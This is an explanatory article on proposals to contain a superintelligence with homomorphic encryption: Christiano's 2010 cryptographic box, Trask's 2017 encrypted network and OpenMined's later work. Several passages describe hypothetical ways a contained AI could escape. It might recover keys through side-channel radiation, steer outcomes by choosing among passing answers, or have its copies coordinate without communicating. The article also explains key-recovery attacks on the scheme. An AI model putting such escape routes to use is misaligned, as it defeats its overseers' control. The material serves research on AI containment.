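# Homomorphic-encryption boxing: Andrew Trask's proposal for an AI whose outputs only a key holder can read

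## Computing on encrypted data, and the first proposal to box an AI with it (2009–2016)

In March 2017 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask published a tutorial, "Building Safe A.I.", in which he trained a small neural network whose weights and predictions stayed encrypted. He suggested that people could build a superintelligence the same way, so that it could learn without limit but act on the world only through a human who held the key to its outputs. The proposal combines boxing, an old idea in AI safety, with homomorphic encryption, a fairly young branch of cryptography.

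The goal is to box the AI, which means keeping it safe by limiting how it can affect the outside world. *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) describes the usual version, in which the AI can influence the world only through "a narrow and carefully controlled channel" until people have judged it safe. One problem is that the computer running the AI gives off heat and radio waves whose pattern depends on what it is computing. Engineers call such an unintended path a side channel, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with one.

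A readable message is called plaintext, and its encrypted form is called ciphertext. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the secret key. The key holder is the person or group that has the secret key and so decides what becomes readable. Under ordinary encryption, nobody else can do anything useful with a ciphertext except store it or send it on. Homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted numbers without being able to read them, and the result is another ciphertext. Cryptographers wanted this mainly for outsourced computing. In an example from American Scientist's *Alice and Bob in Cipherspace*, Bob runs programs on Alice's encrypted file, learns nothing about its contents, and sends back a result that only Alice can read.

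### A small example

*Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications* (2014), by the MIT engineers Zhou and Wornell, describes a scheme that Trask later used. A small version of it needs only school arithmetic. Suppose the secret key is T = 3 and the scale, which is public, is w = 16. A ciphertext is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the key holder decrypts it by computing (a + 3b)/16 and rounding to the nearest whole number.

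The key holder, whose secret key is 3, encrypts a message x by picking a random b and a small random error e, then computing a = 16x + e − 3b. The encrypted message is the pair (a, b). With x = 2, b = 5 and e = 1, the pair is (18, 5). With x = 5, b = 7 and e = −2, it is (57, 7). Someone without the key can add the two messages by adding their pairs entry by entry, or multiply a message by a whole number by multiplying both entries of its pair by that number.

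| Operation | Ciphertext | a + 3b | Divided by 16 | Decrypts to | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 2 | (18, 5) | 33 | 2.06 | 2 | 1 |
| Encrypt 5 | (57, 7) | 78 | 4.88 | 5 | −2 |
| Add the two | (75, 12) | 111 | 6.94 | 7 | −1 |
| Multiply the first by 3 | (54, 15) | 99 | 6.19 | 6 | 3 |
| Multiply the first by 9 | (162, 45) | 297 | 18.56 | 19 (should be 18) | 9 |

The last row fails because of the error. Cryptographers call these small random errors noise. Noise hides the message, grows with each operation, and makes decryption fail if it grows too large. Here the limit is w/2, or 8, because rounding removes noise smaller than that but gives the wrong number when the noise is larger.

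Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. (18 + 3·5) × (57 + 3·7) = 33 × 78 = 2,574, and 2,574/16² is about 10.05, which rounds to the correct product, 2 × 5 = 10. But someone without the key can't work out the sums in brackets, so they have to multiply out the brackets and keep the parts separate. This gives a ciphertext of three numbers, (1026, 411, 35), which only the longer key (1, 3, 9) can decrypt. Each multiplication lengthens the ciphertext again unless a further step shortens it, and each message also multiplies the other's noise. This is why designers count multiplications and worry much less about additions.

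The noise is necessary because it protects the key. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that (18, 5) encrypts 2. She writes 18 + 5T = 32 and gets T = 2.8. In the miniature example, she would correctly guess 3. In a real scheme, the key has many unknown entries, and all arithmetic wraps around at some large number q, as hours do on a clock. She then has to solve a large system of equations, each slightly wrong. The schoolbook method adds multiples of one equation to another, which also multiplies the errors until they hide the answer. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations with added noise, and most modern homomorphic encryption is secure only if LWE is hard. Cryptographers believe it is, but nobody has proved it. In Zhou and Wornell's scheme, even the public key is a set of noisy equations about the secret key, so anyone can encrypt with it, but recovering the secret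 key from it means solving LWE.

### Gentry's result

The idea of computing on ciphertexts dates from the late 1970s, but for thirty years the known schemes supported either addition or multiplication, not both. Addition and multiplication on single bits are enough to build the logical operations computers use, so a scheme that supported any number of each could run any program on encrypted data. Such a scheme is called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE).

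Craig Gentry, a Stanford graduate student, had an encryption scheme that could handle moderately complicated calculations before the ciphertexts became too noisy to decrypt. According to Stanford Engineering, the solution came in the summer of 2008, when he was an intern at IBM and wondered whether the scheme could handle its own decryption.

Decryption removes noise because it rounds away the error. In the miniature, decryption means multiplying b by 3, adding a, dividing by 16 and rounding. A computer given an encryption of the key, 3, can do this calculation on ciphertexts. It takes in a noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key, and produces a new ciphertext of the same message without seeing the message or the key. The new ciphertext contains only the noise added by the decryption calculation. This step is called bootstrapping. It works if the scheme can run its own decryption and at least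 one more useful operation before the noise grows too large. Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009) proved that a scheme with this property is enough for computations of any kind, and constructed one whose security rests on a problem about geometric grids called lattices.

The scheme required an enormous amount of computation. In *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the theory but called the scheme "completely impractical". Later designs were faster, but bootstrapping was still the main bottleneck, according to Alperin-Sheriff's *Towards practical fully homomorphic encryption*. Zhou and Wornell made their scheme faster by not supporting arbitrary programs. It supports addition, linear transformations and weighted inner products, which can be combined to build polynomials up to a certain degree. That is enough for a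 small neural network, but not for an AI that has to run indefinitely.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

About eighteen months after Gentry's paper, Paul Christiano proposed using FHE to contain a dangerous AI, a use cryptographers had not had in mind. Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, described himself at the time as a cryptographer. He published the proposal, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk was a major topic. He imagines that someone brings you the code of a self-improving AI called Hal, which is probably clever enough to design a safe ("friendly") AI and probably dangerous to switch on. He also supposes that researchers have an automatic test that certifies some programs as friendly. The procedure then runs as follows.

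1. Encrypt Hal's code, together with whatever data about the world Hal needs, and run it in encrypted form. Anything Hal outputs is a ciphertext.
2. After a set time, destroy Hal and keep the encrypted output.
3. Run the friendliness test on that output, also under encryption. The result is one encrypted bit, pass or fail.
4. Decrypt that bit and nothing else. If it reads "fail", stop.
5. If it reads "pass", run the program that Hal wrote, still encrypted, and decrypt only what that program outputs.

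No human reads anything from Hal. The test can also check for something other than friendliness. Christiano points out that if a problem has a single checkable answer, the same filter would release the answer only if it were correct. If several answers would pass, Hal could still exert some influence by choosing among them.

Several readers doubted that one could encrypt a program as well as its data. Christiano answered that a program is data to the interpreter that runs it, so the computer can run an ordinary, readable interpreter with an encrypted AI as its input. Another reader cited a theorem by Boaz Barak and colleagues on the impossibility of hiding a program's workings. That theorem concerns obfuscation, where whoever runs the scrambled program can read its results. Under homomorphic encryption the results stay encrypted, so the theorem does not apply.

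The security argument relies on the guarantee that, in a sound public-key scheme, nobody without the secret key can efficiently tell the encryptions of two different messages apart. Suppose that Hal, while running encrypted, could affect the world in some way that a computer could detect, such as by warming the processor in a particular rhythm. Then you could run two ciphertexts, one of Hal and one of a harmless program of the same length, and break the encryption by checking which one produced the effect. If the encryption is unbreakable, Hal can have no such effect. The argument covers heat, radio emission and side channels that nobody has thought of yet, and it holds however intelligent Hal is. However, it depends on the assumption that the underlying lattice problem is hard. Commenters noted that a proof of that would also settle whether P differs from NP, the open question of whether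 problems with easily checked solutions are always easy to solve.

The proposal also assumes that Hal runs, in Christiano's words, "sufficiently isolated from the private key". Some machine has to use that key, at least to decrypt the one bit, and that machine has side channels of its own. Christiano worried that a powerful enough AI might recover the key from the faint radiation those computations give off, if the data fed to it included detailed sensor readings. He suggested doing the key computations on a quantum computer, or destroying the key and keeping a crippled version that could decrypt only approved outputs. He did not know how to construct the crippled key, and conceded that it was probably impossible without quantum mechanics. In a much later comment, he said that he no longer endorsed the idea, and clarified that the machine that encrypts and holds the key must leak nothing,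 while the machine that runs the encrypted AI can leak any amount of information.

One commenter observed that a curious key holder could always decrypt a rejected answer. Christiano agreed that this was a problem, and his remedy was the crippled key.

### The dispute over the test

Most of the argument in the comments was about the test, which Christiano called the weak point of the scheme. The main objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about friendly AI for a decade. He argued that the box would be useful only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it built was friendly, but could not build a friendly AI directly. He put the probability of all that at "very low". The proof techniques he had in mind would start from a fairly simple program, written by people with good intentions, and show that each self-modification preserved those intentions.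 They would not help verify a finished mind from an untrusted source, which he thought would take considerably stronger methods.

Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that Hal would be the one finding it. The test would only have to check, line by line, a proof that Hal supplied with the program, rather than work out for itself whether an arbitrary program was friendly. Another commenter compared this to a system of equations whose every solution encodes a friendly AI. Researchers might one day be able to write down such a system but not solve it, and still find it trivial to check a solution that someone gave them. The test can also reject good programs without much harm, but it must never accept a bad one, because a superintelligence will be searching for a bad program that passes.

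Yudkowsky denied that verifying friendliness would be easier than producing it, but he didn't post his full explanation because it had grown too long. The main difficulty is probably one that Christiano conceded. Someone has to define friendliness in a formal language before any proof can exist, and he allowed that this might be as hard as the original problem. A proof checker only confirms that a program meets the definition, so it would also approve a program that meets a wrong definition.

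Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (20 December 2010), turned to mathematics, where the definition is not in doubt. It aimed to get the proof of a theorem from a hostile AI without letting the AI choose which proof to give, since the choice of proof might carry a harmful message. Separate copies of the AI each face one yes-or-no question. The first questions ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Once some length succeeds, the next question is whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0. The filter reports "yes" only when a copy has produced a valid proof that fits the question, and people reward or punish the copy accordingly. Together, the answers spell out a single proof, so the AI cannot choose among correct proofs.

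Yudkowsky objected that the copies could coordinate without communicating, by predicting what the others would do. Christiano answered that no copy would gain from this if each cared more about its own immediate reward than about conquering the world later. He granted that the scheme would fail otherwise. Its safety therefore depended on an assumption about what the AI wants, whereas the encrypted box had been attractive because it needed no such assumption.

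An encrypted program would also run very slowly. Christiano guessed that one ordinary processor operation would take about 300 homomorphic ones, and that with dedicated hardware the program might run "only a couple billion times slower", though he hoped that a serious research effort could bring this down to a factor of a hundred. A commenter added that the program has to touch every memory location on each access, to hide from the computer which one it is reading, and that with 500 megabytes of memory this alone could make it 500 million times slower. The same commenter noticed that a neural network with public wiring would avoid this slowdown, because the computer has to evaluate every neuron anyway and there is no need to hide which ones feed into which.

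## Trask's 2017 tutorial: how the encrypted network works

*Building Safe A.I.* (17 March 2017) is a blog post with Python code. Trask wanted to protect valuable networks from theft, so that a company could train one on computers it does not trust. He also wanted to control a superintelligence, which he hoped could become smart enough to cure cancer. The key holder could release the network by decrypting all of it, or decrypt only single predictions, which Trask wrote "seems safer".

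Christiano had put an automatic test at the exit of his box and let no human read anything the AI wrote. Trask's design has no such test, and the key holder reads whichever predictions he or she chooses to decrypt.

### Encrypting the network instead of the data

Most researchers who combined neural networks with homomorphic encryption wanted to protect data. In *CryptoNets*, Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016) converted a trained network so that it could run on encrypted inputs. The owner of medical records could then send them to a cloud service in encrypted form. Trask described CryptoNets as training on encrypted data, which is a harder problem. In *Silenzio* (2025), a later system that does train on encrypted data, the client encrypts the data once and the server trains the network without further contact.

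Trask encrypts the network's weights and leaves the training data readable. His reason was that encrypted data ties a network to one key. If a thousand customers each encrypt their data under their own key, he argued, nobody can train a single network on all of it. That was not strictly true even in 2017. *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, by Chen, Dai and colleagues, credits a 2012 paper with a kind of encryption that allows computation on data encrypted under different keys. But Trask's alternative is simpler. A company trains a network for a while, encrypts it, and sends it to a data owner, who trains it further on data that never leaves the owner's premises. The company then decrypts the network, encrypts it under a new key and sends it to the next data owner.

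Encryption protects against theft only by hiding what the network learned elsewhere. The data owner has the data and the training program, and could use them to train an unencrypted network.

Trask also wrote that, from the AI's perspective, the whole outside world would be encrypted. This doesn't follow from his design, in which only the network's outputs are unreadable. Its inputs are readable, and the encrypted calculation gives the same answers as an ordinary one, so the network can learn as much from its data as an unencrypted network could. Few researchers have pursued encrypting a network to contain it, and Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) still present homomorphic encryption for neural networks mainly as a way to keep data confidential.

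### Integers and the public key

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights. To make a prediction, a program multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. To train the network, the program compares the prediction with the right answer and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nearly all of these calculations are additions and multiplications.

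The encryption scheme works on whole numbers, so Trask multiplies decimals by 1,000. For example, 0.2 × 0.5 becomes 200 × 500 = 100,000. Because both factors were scaled, the program must divide the product by 1,000 twice to get 0.1.

The program then encrypts the starting weights with the public key. In the scheme Trask borrowed from Zhou and Wornell, the public key comes from a technique called key switching, which converts a ciphertext for one secret key into a ciphertext of the same message for another. In the miniature scheme from the previous section, the secret key is 3 and the scale is 16. The scaled message 16x is a sort of ciphertext that anyone can read by dividing by 16, and switching it to the key 3 encrypts it.

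To make this possible, the key holder publishes a noisy encryption of each power of two, built like the earlier pairs but with the power of two in place of 16x. For 16, b = 7 and e = −2 give the pair (−7, 7). For 64, b = 4 and e = 1 give (53, 4). To encrypt 5, someone multiplies it by 16 to get 80, writes 80 as 64 + 16, and adds the two pairs to get (46, 11). The key holder computes (46 + 3·11)/16 ≈ 4.94 and rounds it to 5.

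The powers of two keep the noise down, because adding a few pairs only adds their errors. Multiplying the pair for 1 by 80 instead would also multiply its error by 80, and the miniature tolerates an error of less than 8.

Key switching also shortens the product of two ciphertexts, which is longer than either of them. The key holder publishes similar pairs for the entries of the longer key, (1, 3, 9), and anyone can use them to turn a three-number ciphertext back into a two-number one.

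### Replacing the sigmoid

The sigmoid contains an exponential and a division, and the scheme supports neither. Trask replaced it with the first terms of its Taylor series, a standard way to approximate a function with a polynomial:

1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480

| x | Polynomial | True sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7313 | 0.7311 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 1.194 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 2.300 | 0.982 |
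| 10 | 190.5 | 0.99995 |

The polynomial is very accurate near zero and useless beyond about 3. A month after the tutorial, Dahl (2017) showed the effect of this limit in *Private Deep Learning with MPC*. He retrained Trask's small networks under secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute together on data split among them so that none sees the whole. One network learned to copy the first of three input bits, although for one input it predicted 5.52, far outside a true sigmoid's range of 0 to 1. He also trained a larger network on XOR, which depends on whether two bits differ. Its error briefly stayed near 0.5, then jumped to about 4 × 10²² within 100 rounds of training.

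Suppose, for example, that the weighted sum is 4 and the right answer is 1. The polynomial gives 2.3, so the error is 1 − 2.3 = −1.3, and the program should lower the weights. But the training rule multiplies the error by the slope of the sigmoid, which it computes as output × (1 − output). For a true sigmoid this slope is always positive. Here it is 2.3 × (−1.3) = −2.99. Multiplying the error by this slope gives about +3.9, so the program raises the weights and the next sum is even larger.

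Dahl found that using more Taylor terms made the collapse faster once it began, while using fewer delayed it until about round 550. Fitting a polynomial to the sigmoid over the whole range from −10 to 10 worked better, and the network then ran for 10,000 rounds and got seven of eight inputs right. He wasn't sure how Trask had avoided the problem, but guessed that small starting weights and small updates had kept the sums near zero for the first few hundred rounds. The Taylor polynomial also fails on unencrypted numbers, so encryption doesn't cause the collapse.

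Trask also listed division, with a question mark, as an operation that "works out of the box", because dividing by x is the same as multiplying by 1/x. But someone has to find 1/x first, and the scheme has no operation for that if x is encrypted. Zhou and Wornell show how to compute polynomials, and 1/x isn't a polynomial. A program could approximate it over a limited range, as with the sigmoid, but this would take more multiplications.

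The listed code works because it only divides by readable numbers, such as the scale of 1,000. Even this probably works only because the code leaves out the modulus q, the number at which a real scheme wraps around. Division goes wrong once numbers have wrapped. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 15 wraps around to 3, so dividing it by 3 gives 1 instead of 5.

### The film-review experiment

In Trask's larger test, a network classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. He adapted the network from a Udacity online course. The reviews are not encrypted, so the program can first count how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, then drop common words that occur about equally often in both. Each remaining word gets eight encrypted weights, one for each hidden unit. These units compute the intermediate values between input and prediction.

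For each review, training goes as follows.

1. Add up the encrypted weights of the words that occur in the review, and divide by the number of words. The result is eight encrypted hidden values.
2. Multiply these by a second set of encrypted weights, add the products, and apply the approximate sigmoid. The result is an encrypted prediction.
3. If the review is positive, subtract an encryption of 1 from the prediction. If it is negative, leave the prediction as it is, because the right answer is 0. Either way, the result is the encrypted error.
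4. Multiply the error back through the network and subtract a tenth of the result from the weights, which remain encrypted.

The error in step 3 omits the sigmoid's slope, so the runaway described above cannot start in the same way. A prediction of 2.3 for a positive review gives an error of +1.3, and the program correctly lowers the weights.

None of these steps needs the secret key, though the program uses it to decrypt each prediction for display, "so we can watch what's happening". The log ends after 1,042 reviews, of which the network classified 788 (75.6%) correctly. Its accuracy rose from 69% on the first 501 reviews to 81% on the next 500, so it was clearly learning. At its speed of about two reviews a second, a single pass through the roughly 24,000 training reviews would take over three hours. In *Removing Noise*, a blogger trained an unencrypted version of the same course network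 at about 250 reviews a second. It was 74.4% correct after 1,001 reviews, against 75.0% for Trask's at the same point. The settings and computers may have differed, but encryption seems to have made training about a hundred times slower, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The 75.6% is accuracy on the training reviews, not on reviews held out for testing. The program scored each review before learning from it, but it had probably already used that review's label to choose its vocabulary. It also counted a prediction as positive if it was above the average of all predictions so far, rather than above 0.5. A network whose predictions all lay between 0.6 and 0.7 could therefore score well, and only someone with the key can compute the average. The code contains a test routine, but it compares the still-encrypted output with 0.5, so it is probably left over from the unencrypted course version.

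### Attacks on the scheme

Trask thought that YASHE or FV, two more advanced schemes, would have been the best choice. He picked Zhou and Wornell's because it was easier to explain, and warned that it was "possibly less secure". Seven months earlier, *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay, 2016) had described three attacks on it.

The most serious attack recovers the secret key. The attacker sends the key holder specially built ciphertexts and reads the decryptions. In the miniature, one ciphertext is enough. The attacker submits (0, 16), the key holder computes (0 + 3·16)/16 = 3, and 3 is the key. In the full scheme, a ciphertext has n entries and encrypts a message of m numbers, and the secret part of the key is a table with n − m columns. Each request reveals one column, so with the suggested settings, n = 256 and m = 128, the attacker needs 128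 requests. Bogos and colleagues ran the attack at those settings and recovered the key.

To do this, someone must be able to submit ciphertexts to the key holder and learn what they decrypt to. A network confined to the encrypted computation can do neither, because it has no access to the raw ciphertexts that represent it and never sees a decryption. The people who run the computer could send the key holder (0, 16) in place of a prediction, and they would have the key if the key holder told them the result. The attack is therefore a threat mainly to Trask's first aim, protection from theft. Homomorphic schemes in general are exposed to attacks of this kind because anyone can alter their ciphertexts, so a key holder using any such scheme has to be careful about whose ciphertexts to decrypt.

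Another attack applies to Trask's plan to send a network from one data owner to the next. The noise in this scheme is in the public key, and encrypting a message adds none. A ciphertext is therefore an exact sum of published numbers, and the only unknowns are the binary digits of the message. One ciphertext gives too few equations to solve for them. But if the company encrypts the same network under enough different public keys, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts and solve the equations with ordinary algebra. Trask thought that two data owners could not know that they had received the same network.

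The remaining attack requires encryptions of a secret number and of the same number with various known amounts added. Adding in binary means carrying digits, and the carries leave traces in the ciphertexts that reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Because the scheme adds no fresh noise when it encrypts, the same message always gives the same ciphertext under a fixed public key. In the miniature, 5 always becomes (46, 11), so anyone who suspects that a ciphertext contains 5 can encrypt 5 and compare. Christiano's argument that an encrypted AI cannot use side channels requires that nobody can tell the encryptions of two messages apart, so it does not apply to this scheme.

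### The missing noise

The listing where Trask introduces key switching has a more basic flaw. To create the noise, the program draws random numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies them by 1, and converts them to integers. In Python this conversion drops everything after the decimal point, so every noise value appears to be zero.

Without noise, anyone could compute the secret key from the public key. Suppose again that the secret is T = 3. The published pair for the number 1, with b = 4 and no error, is (1 − 3·4, 4), or (−11, 4). Since −11 = 1 − 4T, T = (1 + 11)/4 = 3. The real key has one such secret number for each entry of the message, and anyone could find them all from a single column of the public key if its random number b isn't zero.

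Putting the noise back would not make the encryption secure. In the listing, each equation contains only one secret number, a digit from 0 to 9, so an attacker could try all ten digits and keep the one that fits best. Learning with errors is hard only when each equation mixes many unknowns, and Zhou and Wornell's suggested settings have 128 in each.

The missing noise and modulus probably also explain how the network could train for so long. In one of Zhou and Wornell's examples, the noise starts at no more than about 3,000 but can reach 2⁵⁹, the limit for correct decryption, after one multiplication of two ciphertexts. Each film review takes about five multiplications in a row: one for the weighted sum, three for the fifth-degree polynomial and one for the weight update. The next review starts from the updated weights, so 1,042 reviews need more than 5,000 multiplications in a row. A secure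 version would need either bootstrapping, which the scheme lacks, or impractically large settings.

Trask called his code "toy-ish" and said that the idea would work with any scheme that can add and multiply encrypted numbers. The tutorial shows that a program can use this arithmetic to train a small network without reading its weights. But anyone who had the public key from his listing could have read them, so the box was not secure. His program's speed of two reviews a second is also a poor guide to how fast a secure version would run, because it skipped the most computationally demanding parts of the encryption.

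## OpenMined and the cost of encrypted networks (2017–2026)

Less than three months after the tutorial, Trask applied encrypted networks to surveillance. In *Safe crime detection* (2017), he proposed a detector that would invade the privacy only of criminals and terrorists. The authorities would receive its predictions instead of everyone's messages. His prototype was an encrypted network that recognises spam. In *Privacy Preserving AI*, a talk at MIT in about 2020, he compared this kind of system to an airport sniffer dog, which can pick out a dangerous bag without anyone opening the others.

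The tutorial restricted a network's outputs to protect the world from the network, while here the same restriction protects the public from the key holder. This protection works only if the detector looks for what the authorities say it does, which is hard for outsiders to check because the detector is encrypted. Most of Trask's later work was about protecting data in this way, with much less about containing an AI.

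### From homomorphic encryption to shared numbers

Trask's open-source community, OpenMined, started in mid-2017. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) dates OpenMined's main software library, PySyft, to July of that year. According to an early OpenMined description, *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*, the aim was to let people train networks under homomorphic encryption without being experts in it. OpenMined planned to send encrypted networks to data owners for training, as in the tutorial, and to pay the owners for the improvement through a blockchain marketplace.

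Trask already knew that homomorphic encryption would be too slow for large networks. In *OpenMined*, a 2017 interview with IBTimes UK, he said it was great for small models, but that secure multi-party computation (MPC) was "a lot more feasible" for big ones.

In MPC, the parties split each number into random shares. Suppose Alice and Bob want to hold the number 5 jointly, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A program gives Alice a random number, say 71, and gives Bob 34, because 71 + 34 is 105, which wraps around to 5. Either share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so its holder learns nothing about the 5. If they also hold the number 3, with 60 for Alice and 43 for Bob, they can add the two numbers by each adding their own shares. Alice gets 131, which wraps around to 31, and Bob gets 77. Those add up to 108, or 8 after wrapping.

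Multiplication is harder because each party's share has to meet the other's. PySyft used a standard solution, in which a helper prepares two random numbers and their product, say u = 2, v = 7 and uv = 14, and hands out shares of all three. To multiply x = 5 by y = 3, Alice and Bob first reveal x − u = 3 and y − v = −4. This gives nothing away, because neither of them knows u or v. They then use the identity

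xy = uv + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + (x − u)(y − v) = 14 + 21 − 8 − 12 = 15.

The right-hand side only multiplies shared numbers by public ones, so each party can work out a share of the answer alone.

The arithmetic in multi-party computation (MPC) takes little computing power, and there is no noise to remove. But the parties have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two shared numbers, and they can read everything if they pool their shares. Trask put the slowdown for neural-network predictions at 13 times, assuming a fast connection between the machines. He also liked that MPC could hide both the network and the data without tying either to one pair of keys. In 2017 he had objected to encrypting data because it would be tied to one pair.

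The change was complete by November 2018, when *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) described PySyft as a framework for MPC, federated learning and differential privacy. Federated learning sends a model to wherever the data is, trains it there and collects only the updated model. Differential privacy adds random errors to results so that nobody can use them to learn about any one person. Training a small network took 10.1 seconds in PySyft and 0.22 seconds in ordinary PyTorch. This 46-fold slowdown came from the framework itself, so it doesn't measure the overhead of MPC.

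OpenMined brought homomorphic encryption back in 2021 as a separate library. Benaissa, Retiat and colleagues (2021) tested it on handwritten digits in *TenSEAL*. Their network classified an encrypted image in 0.89 seconds and got 97.4% of the test images right, compared with 97.7% without encryption. It had only three layers and needed six multiplications in a row, few enough to avoid bootstrapping. They encrypted the images and left the weights readable, the reverse of Trask's tutorial.

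Hall and colleagues cut the computation time further by encrypting less. In their system the data owner runs the first layers of the network unencrypted, then encrypts the intermediate result and sends it to the model owner, who runs the remaining layers. Moving more layers to the data owner reduced the time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds, but also exposed more of the network to theft by the data owner.

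### Outside audits

By 2023 Trask was applying these tools to the oversight of AI companies. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, including Trask, argued in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) that outsiders could use the tools to test a company's model without getting a copy of it. They noted that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks.

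Beers and Toner (2025) describe two trials in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The first was part of a project by the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. Researchers wrote code to study the recommendations of the video platform Dailymotion. The company reviewed the code and ran it on its own data, which the researchers never saw. The researchers found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

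The second trial involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute wanted to test a model on biology questions without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights private. OpenMined put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can certify which program it ran. The evaluation took under two hours. Both sides used public stand-ins, an old model, GPT-2, and a public set of questions. An enclave is fast because it computes on readable data inside the protected hardware, but its users have to trust that hardware.

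OpenMined's main technical goal is now what it calls attribution-based control. Its *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* defines this as letting people who supply data decide which predictions their data supports, and letting users decide which sources to rely on. The organisation lists loss of control among the risks this could reduce, but the method would spread control among many data owners, with no single key holder. In March 2026 OpenMined named AI auditors among the groups it serves, along with publishers, creators and genomics researchers.

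Trask was by then a senior research scientist at DeepMind and close to finishing a doctorate at Oxford, according to *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, Foresight Institute's announcement of his 2026 talk. In the talk he planned to combine deep learning, cryptography and distributed systems into a theory of "Secure AI". As late as October 2018, the programme for another of his talks, O'Reilly's *Building safe artificial intelligence with OpenMined* (2018), had listed homomorphic encryption among the "fundamental tools of technical AI safety". But he does not appear to have repeated the claim that encryption could control a superintelligence.

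### Why encrypted networks are slow

Most encrypted neural networks now use CKKS, a scheme that works on approximate decimal numbers. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once. This saves a lot of computation, but each ciphertext is a pair of very long polynomials whose coefficients can be integers of thousands of bits. Moving a number to a different position in the ciphertext also requires a key switch, the operation that Trask's scheme used to shorten products.

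Even unencrypted weights take up more space, because a program has to convert them to the same kind of polynomial as the ciphertexts before multiplying the two. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cerium* that Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, needs 112 terabytes of memory in this form, compared with about 16 gigabytes normally. They reduced the requirement a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in the converted weights. Encrypted weights probably couldn't be compressed nearly as much, since encryption makes them look random.

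Like the scheme in the tutorial, CKKS can only add and multiply, so programmers have to replace every other function with a polynomial. Trask had to replace only one sigmoid, but a language model also uses division, square roots and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, in every layer. Magri, Marsh and Gebheim argue in *Meeting in the Middle* (2026) that general-purpose FHE makes neural networks impractical for this reason, and suggest designing networks that use simple polynomials from the start.

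Each multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's budget, which bootstrapping has to restore, and a language model needs a great many bootstraps. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes 18.8 milliseconds for a single bootstrap on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

Bootstrapping does not always take the most time, however. For one layer of Llama-3-8B processing a single token (a word or part of a word), *MOAI* (2026) lists, among other steps, about 18 seconds for multiplying by weights and 3.4 seconds for three bootstraps. Those weights are unencrypted. Trask's design would encrypt them, which would add a key switch to each multiplication and make the slowest step even slower.

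### Measured speeds

In *Private AI*, Lauter (2021) credits CryptoNets (2016) with the first neural-network predictions on homomorphically encrypted data. CryptoNets took 570 seconds to classify up to 8,192 handwritten digits. A full batch averaged 0.07 seconds per digit, but a single digit still took nine and a half minutes. CryptoNets did not encrypt its weights. Benaissa and colleagues mention one system, E2DM (2018), that did. E2DM classified 64 digits in 1.69 seconds with a smaller network, so Trask's arrangement is workable for predictions on that scale.

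Recent language-model systems protect a user's prompt from the company that runs the model, but the company keeps the weights in readable form. Most published timings are for the first pass, in which the model reads the whole prompt and produces one new token. Jayashankar and colleagues ran this pass for Llama-3-8B on a 128-token prompt. Timings for the same task appear in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) and in work by You and colleagues.

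| System | Hardware | Time for a 128-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | One B200 | 241 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Eight B200s | 43 s |
| *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |

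Without encryption, the same pass takes 0.02 seconds on one B200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Encryption makes the pass about 12,000 times slower on that chip (241/0.02). The system of You and colleagues probably reduces the overhead to a few thousand times, though they give no unencrypted time for comparison. Both figures may understate the overhead, because a chip running without encryption can process many short prompts at once, while one prompt already puts a heavy load on these encrypted systems.

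Even so, this is far better than Christiano's 2010 guess of a couple of billion, partly because neural networks avoid the memory problem that a commenter had raised. The software is also improving quickly. On one A100, an older chip, You and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a small language model, 24.5 times faster than previously reported. Special-purpose chips may add less than one would expect, because Jayashankar and colleagues found that ordinary graphics chips already came within a factor of 4.4 of the best proposed design.

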